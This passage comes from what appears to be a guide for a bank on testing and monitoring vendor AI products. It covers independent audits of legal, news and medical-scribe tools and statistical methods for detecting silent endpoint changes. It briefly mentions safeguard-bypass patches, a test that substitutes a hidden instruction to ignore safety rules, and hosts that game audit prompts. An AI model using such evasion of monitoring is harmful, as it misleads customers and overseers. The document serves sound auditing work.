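*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products on 202 questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't select the ones the tools had answered badly. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 depended on a particular court or a recent change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Forty came word for word from an existing benchmark and a bar exam course, and the researchers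 wrote or adapted the rest.

People with legal training scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and cited sources that supported it, and as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. A fourth scorer, who hadn't seen the first three scorers' labels, agreed with them on 41 of 48 answers, for a kappa of 0.77.

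| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

The 95% Wilson interval is about 12% to 23% for a rate of 17%, and 27% to 40% for Westlaw's 33%. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without a legal database. Ask Practical Law AI has about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it rarely gave a complete answer. When incomplete answers are excluded, its rate is about 46%, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI.

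Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and one false statement was enough to fail an answer. If errors were equally likely in every word, Lexis+ AI's failure rate would rise from 17% to about 26% if its answers averaged 350 words. Length might therefore explain roughly half of the difference between the two products' failure rates.

The tools showed which documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could suggest causes for the hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations. It sometimes found the right case but stated the opposite of what the court had decided.

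The test was strong evidence against the claim that document search had solved the problem of hallucination. It didn't measure how often lawyers would get hallucinations in ordinary work, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions. They state that their rates aren't estimates for all legal queries.

### How the two companies replied

Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product, telling Artificial Lawyer (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024) that Ask Practical Law AI wasn't meant for researching primary law. The first version of the study had covered only that Thomson Reuters product because the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the Westlaw tool did worse than Lexis+ AI.

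Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions its customers ask. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements. The company suggested the study had included types of questions its customers rarely or never ask, but it didn't say which.

The 52 questions that contain a false premise or ask for a simple fact can't alone explain the gap. For that, the tool would have had to hallucinate on all 52, leaving 15 hallucinations in the other 150 answers, or 10%, but it often corrected false premises without hallucinating. An unusual mix of questions may explain part of the gap. The company may also have defined accuracy differently, but its reply doesn't give a definition. Nobody outside the company can check, because it didn't publish its questions.

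LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination", but gave no figure. It also explained that "linked" meant the user could open the cited document, which is a much narrower promise than it sounds. Asked about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI cited a real case by a different judge, so the citation led to a real document but the answer was false. As with Pieces' claim about medical summaries, LexisNexis's claim means little without its definition of "linked". LexisNexis said it had released an improved version in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing the old one. It also promoted the result in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which emphasised its lead over Thomson Reuters.

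Two months later, the head of Westlaw product management offered another defence. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, argued that a single error rate lumps together a wrong footnote, a stray false sentence and an answer that is wrong throughout. Lawyers will catch most of the first two when they read the cited cases, and Dahn described the third as quite rare in the company's tests. Dahn added that lawyers would need to check every answer even if the error rate were 1%. The argument is fair for a tool whose users are trained to check it, but it doesn't apply to the bank's letters, because a customer told she has missed a deadline has no case law to look up and little reason to doubt her bank.

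### Newer legal tests

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper from October, still cites the 2024 range of 17% to 33%, although the products have changed since then. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that researchers evaluate legal AI too slowly to keep up with the field, and that their studies measure different tasks. A newer model is not always better. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that GPT-5.1 made up citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

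*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested a feature for surveying the law of all fifty states, which both companies had since begun to sell. Westlaw promised "current and thorough findings" in its marketing. The researchers asked 1,647 yes/no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people draw benefits while they start a business. The reference answers came from a survey that government attorneys spend more than six months compiling.

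Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI made the opposite error, finding only 29% of the existing laws. The usual margin of error would be about 2.4 points, but the true margin is wider because the test repeats the same 40 kinds of question across states.

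Some of the shortfall may come from how the researchers had to use the products. Westlaw's search box took only 300 characters, so they cut most of the background that came with each question. Lexis+ AI could search all states at once or up to three at a time. The researchers tried 24 questions both ways, and 12 answers changed. Accuracy was 66% when searching all states and 83% when searching up to three.

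The reference answers were also incomplete. The researchers had included STARA, a tool some of them had developed, which scored 83%. When they checked the 181 laws that STARA had apparently invented, they found that 135 were real laws the government's attorneys had missed, and STARA's score rose to 92%. They didn't correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, mainly because Westlaw's tool had 596 such answers to check.

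That makes the comparison uneven, but correcting for it would probably still leave Westlaw's tool and Lexis+ AI far behind STARA. On three questions where the researchers checked every tool, the attorneys had missed seven states. Westlaw's tool had found five of them and Lexis+ AI had found three. If those rates held for all 135 missing laws, Westlaw's score would rise to about 61% and Lexis+ AI's would fall to about 63%. Seven cases are very few to extrapolate from, but the correction might erase the difference between the two products.

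Other legal products have done well. The evaluation company Vals AI put 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage (*VLAIR*, 2025). Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each reply without knowing which product it came from. The products averaged 78% to 81% for accuracy. On an overall score that also counted citations and presentation, they got 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for practising lawyers who worked without generative AI.

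With 200 questions, the margin of error on each accuracy score could be almost 6 points, so the test can't rank the four products. The lawyers may also have lost marks for brevity, because they left out points that the reference answers required. They had fewer scores of zero than the products. Every product except ChatGPT did much worse on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, which fits the poor results on fifty-state surveys.

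Vendors volunteered for this test and could withdraw before publication. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't opt in and that vLex withdrew. Lexis+ AI had already withdrawn from the parts published in Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* earlier that year. The results therefore cover only vendors that were willing to have them published, though a company might withdraw for reasons unrelated to its score. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

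### AI assistants and the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much broader test with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. The journalists used their judgement instead of a fixed answer key, which would be hard to keep current when the right answer can change overnight.

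The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers from four AI assistants. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and each of the others in fewer than 25%. Gemini had a significant issue of some kind in 76% of its answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%, so the overall 45% is not a very good guide to any one assistant.

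The same article reports major accuracy errors in 20% of the answers, so the 45% figure is not the share that were false. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports some form of problem in 81%. Because these figures describe the same answers, a critic could quote 81% and a vendor 20%.

The broadcasters had an interest in the results, since assistants compete with them for readers and sometimes misattribute claims to them. They also tested public assistants that answer questions about anything, which is a harder task than a bank sets when it supplies the right policy clause with every complaint. The two groups reported progress in some areas since the BBC's first test in February 2025, and the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

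### Medical notes in Ontario

AI scribes listen to a doctor's appointment and write the medical note. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 of them for health-care providers to buy. In May 2026, the Auditor General of Ontario published the test results behind that decision in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*. Every vendor received the same two recordings of simulated appointments and sent back the notes its product produced. Medical professionals then compared the notes with the recordings.

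All 20 approved products made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine included things nobody had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, although the vendors had declared that their products wrote comprehensive notes.

These figures are shares of products, not of notes. The 60% that named the wrong drug were 12 of the 20 products, and since each product wrote two notes, the error appeared in between 12 and 24 of the 40 notes. The test is even weaker evidence about any single product, because a scribe that got both notes right could still have a true error rate as high as 78%, by the same calculation that gives the 3/n rule for larger samples. Every product was given the same recordings, so one mumbled drug name could have caused many of the failures.

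The procedure could also have concealed errors. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them. The auditor pointed out that vendors could have run a recording several times. If a scribe gets a drug wrong in 30% of attempts, a vendor that picks the best of three notes will submit one with the wrong drug less than 3% of the time. The auditor didn't report that anyone had done this. A bank can rule out this kind of selection by sending the test complaints itself.

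The errors hardly affected which vendors won approval, because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points, while a presence in Ontario counted for 159. A vendor needed 371 points and could have reached that with none for accuracy. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that its mandatory and technical criteria together were enough. It did agree to set minimum scores in future, which would give the same protection as the bank's separate limits for sorting and serious errors.

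Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the tests were several years old and that newer scribes are better. They may well be, but a buyer would need a new test to know by how much. The tests also measured notes before any doctor had corrected them. Guidelines tell Ontario's doctors to review the notes, but the software didn't make them confirm that they had, so the number of errors that reached patients' records is unknown.

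### How large the gap was, and why

| Product tested | What the vendor said | What outsiders measured |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, 2024 | About 90% accurate | 42% accurate, 33% hallucinated |
| Lexis+ AI, 2024 | Linked citations "hallucination-free" | 17% hallucinated |
| Westlaw's fifty-state survey tool, 2026 | "Current and thorough findings" | 58% of answers correct |
| 20 medical scribes, Ontario | Comprehensive notes | 17 missed key details at least once |

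Only Thomson Reuters gave a figure for its error rate, about 10%, and independent testing found a hallucination rate roughly three times as high. This single comparison doesn't justify tripling every vendor's error rate. The other vendors' promises were too vague to compare numerically with test results.

Definitions seem to account for much of the difference. LexisNexis could defend its slogan because the company had promised only that the links worked, and the news study's problem rate was 20%, 45% or 81% depending on what counted as a problem. The choice of questions matters nearly as much. Vendors prefer typical questions and researchers prefer hard ones, which is reasonable given their different purposes. A bank needs typical questions to estimate how many errors to expect each month, and enough hard ones to find where the product fails.

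Good results on one task are also weak evidence of how a model will do on another. Afane and colleagues note that leading general models did poorly on the unemployment insurance questions even though they do well on other legal tasks. Every participant in the Vals AI test struggled with its one fifty-state survey question, but a lawyer who had seen only the headline scores might have trusted an AI tool with that kind of survey.

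### Access and contract terms

Restricted access can limit the size of an independent test. Magesh and colleagues cite a clause in LexisNexis's terms of service that prohibits using software to send questions automatically. They could still test the product and publish the results, but they had to paste every question into a chat window by hand. They attribute their small sample partly to restricted access and partly to the work of scoring answers by hand. To halve their margins of error, they would have needed about 800 questions for each product.

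A tester that cooperates with vendors still depends on them for access. Vals AI had the vendors' permission to send its questions automatically, and it submitted each one at least three times. Near the end of scoring, it found a mistake in one question, but the vendors had already shut off access, so it had to drop the question.

Singapore has tried testing through deployers, who already have access to the products they use. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a government-backed pilot in 2025 that paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had built generative AI applications. They tested whole applications, including the connections to an organisation's own data, where many faults arise. The lessons were mainly about method. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the organisers concluded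 human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. A permanent successor, the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), has been running since July 2025.

The bank has the most leverage before it signs the contract. It can ask for written permission to run automated tests, keep the outputs, show them to its auditors and regulators, and hire an outside firm to repeat the tests. It should also ask for access to continue until scoring is finished, so it can correct faulty questions and rerun them.

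## Detecting changes the vendor makes

The bank approves its assistant based on tests it ran before deployment. The vendor can change what runs behind the endpoint soon after those tests, and it doesn't always tell its customers. The bank therefore has to detect changes and find out whether they have made its assistant worse.

### What can change behind an endpoint

A vendor can train the model further, which alters its weights. Quantisation compresses the model by storing each weight less precisely, for example in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run and its arithmetic slightly less accurate. The vendor can also add its own instructions to the prompt, send some requests to a smaller model when traffic is heavy, or move the model to new chips and software that round numbers differently.

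Vendors commonly change a model to make it faster or cut costs, and also, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, to block newly discovered ways around its safeguards. Some changes are accidents or sabotage. On three occasions in 2025, the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. If a bank rents its model through a cloud platform or a reseller, that company can also make such changes.

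### Pinned versions and retirement dates

A pinned version is a model name, such as the dated claude-opus-4-5-20251101, that the vendor says will refer to the same model until it retires that model. An alias is a name that the vendor can point to a different model. Google Cloud, for example, offers aliases for its Gemini models that always point to the latest stable version. A bank using such an alias could suddenly be running a model it had never tested, so it should use the pinned version of the model it validated. Some current names, such as claude-opus-5-5, contain no date, so the bank has to check the vendor's documentation to learn whether they are pinned.

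Pinned versions don't last long. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and lately it has given little more than that. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would retire Sonnet 4.5, and it did so 61 days later. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own service, but Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so a bank on those platforms has to look up the dates.

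OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and three months' for specialised variants, such as those for coding. It may give as little as two weeks' notice for preview models, and it reserves the right to give less notice for safety or legal reasons. GPT-5 gets the full six months and shuts down on December 11, 2026. But OpenAI announced on October 14 that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, three months later, and gave no reason on its deprecations page. A developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that this was "without required notice".

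Vendors retire tools as well as models. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the end date for its evaluation dashboard and for prompts that customers stored on its servers. The bank should therefore keep its test set, prompts and results on its own systems.

### Three server faults at Anthropic in 2025

A pinned model name doesn't protect a customer from faults in the servers that run the model. Users began to complain about Claude's replies in early August 2025. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and didn't start investigating until late in the month. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the three separate faults it found.

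The first began on August 5, when a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming version with a longer context window. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A user who had reached a wrong server once was likely to return to it with the next message, so some customers got repeated poor replies while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%.

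The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on one type of chip. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English reply might contain a Thai word. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The third fault was the hardest to find. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to pick out the most likely next tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until late August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because its engineers thought they had fixed the underlying problem. Whether the bug appeared depended on the batch size and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Haiku 3.5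 and suspected that it affected two other models.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests and tries each change on a small group of servers first, but these checks missed the faults. The company admits that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". It adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss the mistake. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

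The failure to detect the fault was partly due to the small share of requests it affected. If a share *s* of requests goes to faulty servers, and accuracy on those servers is *d* points lower, overall accuracy falls by *s* × *d*. If the bank's accuracy on misrouted complaints fell from 94% to 74%, its overall score would have fallen by 3.2 points in the worst hour, which a test of 500 complaints might just have detected. In the first three weeks, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the score would have fallen by 0.16 points, and the bank could not have labelled enough complaints to detect that.

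Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Since these incidents, it has built more sensitive evaluations and committed to running them continuously on the servers that customers use. It also says users' reports helped isolate the faults. The bank can learn of faults from its reviewers in a similar way. A sudden rise in the number of drafts they correct should prompt a test, even if every automatic check looks normal.

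### Three product changes at Anthropic in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code got worse although the models behind it stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had waited so long for replies that the program seemed frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly weaker results with much shorter waits. Users disliked the tradeoff, most never changed the default, and Anthropic restored it to high on April 7.

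On March 26, Anthropic tried to make sessions that had been idle for an hour cheaper to resume by deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. A bug made the program delete the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It released a fix on April 10.

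The third change was a line in the system prompt that told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, saw no loss in the evaluations it had chosen, and released it on April 16. It later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to this prompt and plans to release risky changes gradually.

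The three changes did not affect the API, the direct connection through which software calls the model. The bank sends its own prompt over that connection, so the changes would not have affected the bank. A bank that had built its assistant on Anthropic's ready-made agent software might have been affected without the model's name changing.

The bank can make the same mistake in its own prompt. If someone adds a line asking for letters under 100 words, the assistant might start leaving out the claim date. The bank therefore needs a regression test, which reruns a fixed test set to see whether anything got worse, after its own changes as well as the vendor's.

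### Comparing replies with a reference

Rerunning the whole test set every day would be expensive and would still miss small changes. Researchers have developed cheaper tests that check only whether the model's behaviour has changed at all.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of replies to the same prompts. One comes from the endpoint today. The other is the reference, which can come from a trusted copy of the model or from the same endpoint at an earlier date. The tester collects about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts from each side and measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which their characters match. The test statistic is

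D = (average similarity within the old replies) + (average similarity within the new replies) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

If both collections come from the same model, an old reply resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, and D is close to zero. To judge whether D is too large to be due to chance, the tester can pool all the replies, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate D, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D at least as large as the original, the test indicates a change.

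Gao and colleagues ran simulations in which they compressed models or added a hidden statistical watermark to their output. When the test compared tokens, its median detection rate was 77%. Many endpoints return only text, so the test has to compare characters instead, which is harder. When it compared characters from one small Llama model, it always caught 4-bit compression but caught 8-bit compression only 7% of the time, barely above the 5% expected from false alarms alone.

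They then tested 31 Llama endpoints run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so the researchers could run their own copies as the reference. The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. Perplexity's endpoints failed on every model and every set of prompts, and the replies from one of them were about as far from the reference as those of a different company's model. Each audit cost less than $1. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that the team shared nothing with the company before publication.

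A dishonest host could recognise repeated test prompts and answer those with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending the endpoint 100 ordinary prompts, once each. For every prompt, they also generate 100 replies with their own copy of the model. They then use the copy to score all 101 replies by how highly it ranks each chosen token among the likely next tokens. If the endpoint runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of scores, so its positions over the 100 prompts should be evenly spread, which they check with a standard statistical test.

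Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to a substitute model from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was 39% to 64% for 4-bit compression and 86% to 90% for a hidden instruction to ignore the model's safety rules. For 8-bit compression it was 5% to 13%, so a host could probably compress a model to 8 bits without being caught. The method needs the model's weights, so it can be used to check companies that host open-weight models but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

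### Alarms cheap enough to run every hour

Token probabilities contain much more information than text, because they can shift slightly while the chosen token stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues use this in a method called log-probability tracking. They send the letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method averages each token's value over a set of requests and compares the averages from two periods. The test statistic is the average size of the differences across tokens.

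To measure accuracy, the researchers made 290 slightly altered copies of five small open-weight models and calculated how often each method would rate an altered copy as more suspicious than an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.92, a test with 100 algebra questions scored 0.88, and model equality testing scored 0.67. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling for a year would cost about $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with model equality testing.

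Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They reported a change only when the difference between two neighbouring 24-hour periods was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. They reported 37 changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 involved open-weight models, and none occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They call the changes "suspected" because no provider confirmed one. Two companies replied that they couldn't share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

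The bank can use this method only if its vendor returns probabilities, and many don't. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only text. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At temperature 0, rounding makes the model alternate between them. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then always returns the same token.

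The tester first sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then picks five of these, sends each 50 times and stores the results. Each later check sends the five prompts three times each and measures how far the mix of answers has moved from the stored results. One prompt isn't enough, because an unchanged model that picks evenly between two tokens gives the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks. With five such prompts, this happens on all of them in only about one check in 1,000.

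The method, B3IT, scored 0.90 on a similar set of altered models and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best rival that used only text scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they surveyed. They also monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One of these coincided with an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights.

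A slightly different problem is checking whether a reseller supplies the model the customer pays for. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies on each model having its own pattern of answers when asked to pick a letter, number or colour. The method stores 1,000 replies to each of five such questions from a trusted endpoint, usually the vendor's own, and then collects 50 replies to each question from the reseller. Suppose the trusted model picks blue 600 times in 1,000 and the reseller's picks it 18 times in 50, when about 30 would be expected. A chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, gives a p-value of about 0.001. The method then combines the p-values from the five questions into one.

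The evidence clearly separated genuine endpoints from substitutes across 240 possible swaps among 16 models. For the four models in the cost analysis, an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-time cost of less than a dollar to collect the trusted replies. The bank could presumably also compare an endpoint's replies with those it gave in an earlier month.

The bank's choice depends mostly on what its vendor allows. Anthropic's API version of October 21, 2026 removed the temperature setting for every model, and a request that includes it fails. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also hides its reasoning by default, the options are:

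| Method | What the tester needs | Usable on Claude Opus 5.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text, plus earlier replies or a trusted copy | Yes, against earlier replies |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text, plus the model's weights | No |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | No |
| Border inputs (B3IT) | Text at temperature 0, with the first token visible | No |
| Habits in simple choices | Text, plus stored replies from a trusted endpoint | Yes |

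### A changed model may not be a worse one

All five methods detect differences, but many differences are harmless. Zhu and colleagues found that model equality testing flagged one host's copy of a Mistral model every time because the host's software dropped the space at the start of each reply. When they restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%. Miao and colleagues changed the settings around a DeepSeek model without changing the model itself. After moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case, it failed at least 99% of audits. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.39) between the size of a difference in text and the difference in accuracy on programming tasks.

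In a well-known dispute in 2023, many readers of a paper mistakenly took changes in GPT-4 as proof that OpenAI had made it worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the model's March and June versions. Accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 98% to 2%, and the share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

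Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tested composite numbers, the March version called nearly all of them prime and the June version nearly none. By their account, the model had changed its usual guess and had never been good at the task. The programs had failed mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which the scoring counted as an error. Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with an even mix of prime and composite numbers and found that accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked.

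The formatting marks did not show a loss of skill, but they would have broken any product that ran the code directly. The bank can avoid the first mistake by including complaints from customers who have missed the refund deadline as well as from those who haven't. If it tested only customers who could still claim, a model would get every answer right by telling everyone they could claim, and every answer wrong if it began telling everyone they were too late. Chauvin and colleagues also note that the two versions of GPT-4 were openly different models, so the study provides little evidence about secret changes behind a fixed name.

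An alarm should therefore start a regression test. The bank reruns the model on its labelled complaints and compares the results with the stored results, complaint by complaint, using the paired test it would use to compare two vendors. If the sorting is no worse, experts also score a sample of letters. If the sorting results and letter scores are both unchanged, the bank records the date and stores new reference replies for the alarm.

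The buyer should also run a small regression test on a fixed schedule, because alarms miss some faults. A one-letter prompt is unlikely to reveal a fault that affects only four-page complaints, and a dozen requests would probably not trigger an error that affects 0.8% of traffic.

### False alarms in repeated tests

If the bank runs 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

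1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%

and it should expect two or three. With hourly tests, it would get more than 400 a year, which is one reason why log-probability tracking uses such a high threshold.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so each weekly test uses a level of about 0.1%. This keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5% but makes the test slow to detect real problems. Suppose the bank draws 100 complaints at random each week from the labelled set on which its assistant scored 94%. It expects six errors a week, and at the 0.1% level it would raise the alarm only if it found 15 or more. If accuracy fell to 90%, the bank's limit, only 7% of weeks would have that many errors, so the bank would take 14 weeks on average to detect the drop.

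A sequential method does better because it adds up evidence from week to week. Chauvin and colleagues mention CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, as an option for monitoring endpoints. The bank keeps a running total. Each wrong answer raises it by ln(10%/6%), or 0.511, because errors are more likely if accuracy has fallen to 90%. Each right answer lowers it by ln(94%/90%), or 0.0435. After each week's batch, the total becomes

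S(new) = max(0, S(old) + 0.511 × wrong answers − 0.0435 × right answers)

In a normal week with six errors, the sum in the formula goes down by about one, and the total stays at or near zero. Without the floor at zero, a year of good results would build up a large negative total, which a real decline would have to cancel before the total could rise above zero.

The bank raises the alarm when the total reaches a chosen level. By a theorem that Gary Lorden proved in 1971, a level of ln(520), or 6.25, guarantees an average of at least 520 weeks, or ten years, between false alarms. Suppose accuracy falls and the next five weeks bring 9, 12, 8, 13 and 10 errors:

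| Week | Errors in 100 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.94 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.03 |
| 4 | 13 | 5.89 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.08: alarm |

No week comes near 15 errors, but the total passes 6.25 in the fifth week. On average, this chart would take about six weeks to signal a fall to 90%. Smaller declines would take much longer, about five months for a fall to 92%. The bank could detect either fall sooner by testing more complaints each week, which would add little work because the labels already exist and a program does the scoring.

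Serious errors in letters are too rare for a weekly expert review to detect a change reliably. At the 0.5% limit, a weekly sample of 100 letters would contain an average of one error every two weeks, and experts would need eight hours a week to read the sample. The bank can instead save its experts' time for alarms, new model versions and complaints from customers who say a letter was wrong.

### Moving to a new model version

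The vendor will eventually retire the model, and replacing it is a much larger change than these alarms are designed to find. Sixty days is enough time to run an existing test set but probably not to build one. Two experts need about a week to read 947 letters, the sample size that allows one serious error, and the bank may need to repeat the reading. The bank should start testing a replacement when the vendor releases it, without waiting for a retirement notice.

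The bank should first find every place where it uses the old model. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model, and OpenAI includes a shutdown date in the data its software returns about a model. The search should cover any LLM judge and any backup model, since vendors retire those too. The bank should replace the assistant and its judge one at a time, because if both change at once, it can't tell which of them caused a change in the scores.

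Next, the bank checks which settings the new model accepts and what its defaults are. The project team then runs the old prompt on the development complaints and adjusts it where necessary. For example, a prompt full of warnings against the old model's recurring faults may make the new model too cautious.

When the prompt is final, the bank runs both models on the held-out complaints. The new model has to meet the bank's original limits, and the bank compares it with the old one category by category. Experts should read the complaints that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. The bank has to remeasure the judge's error rates, because they can differ between the two models' letters. OpenAI also advises customers to compare response times and costs before they switch.

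The bank can then run the new model in shadow mode on live complaints, with staff still using the old model's drafts. If the two models disagree on far more complaints than they did in the test, the test set may no longer resemble the complaints the bank receives. After that, the bank can give the new model 5% of complaints, or about 2,500 a month, and increase the share as long as reviewers' corrections stay within the usual range. It keeps the old model ready so that it can switch back quickly, which is possible only while the vendor still runs that model.

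Before the retirement date, the bank should run the old model on the full test set several times and save every output. It can't generate them afterwards, and it will need them if a customer disputes an old letter or if an expert later finds a mistake in the reference answers and the bank has to rescore both models.

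## Keeping the benchmark valid over time

Once the bank reuses its test set to check each new model, prompt and vendor change, the test set becomes a benchmark. It becomes outdated as the bank's policies and customers change, so the assistant's score can become a less accurate measure of its real performance even if the vendor changes nothing.

### Outdated answers and a changing mix of complaints

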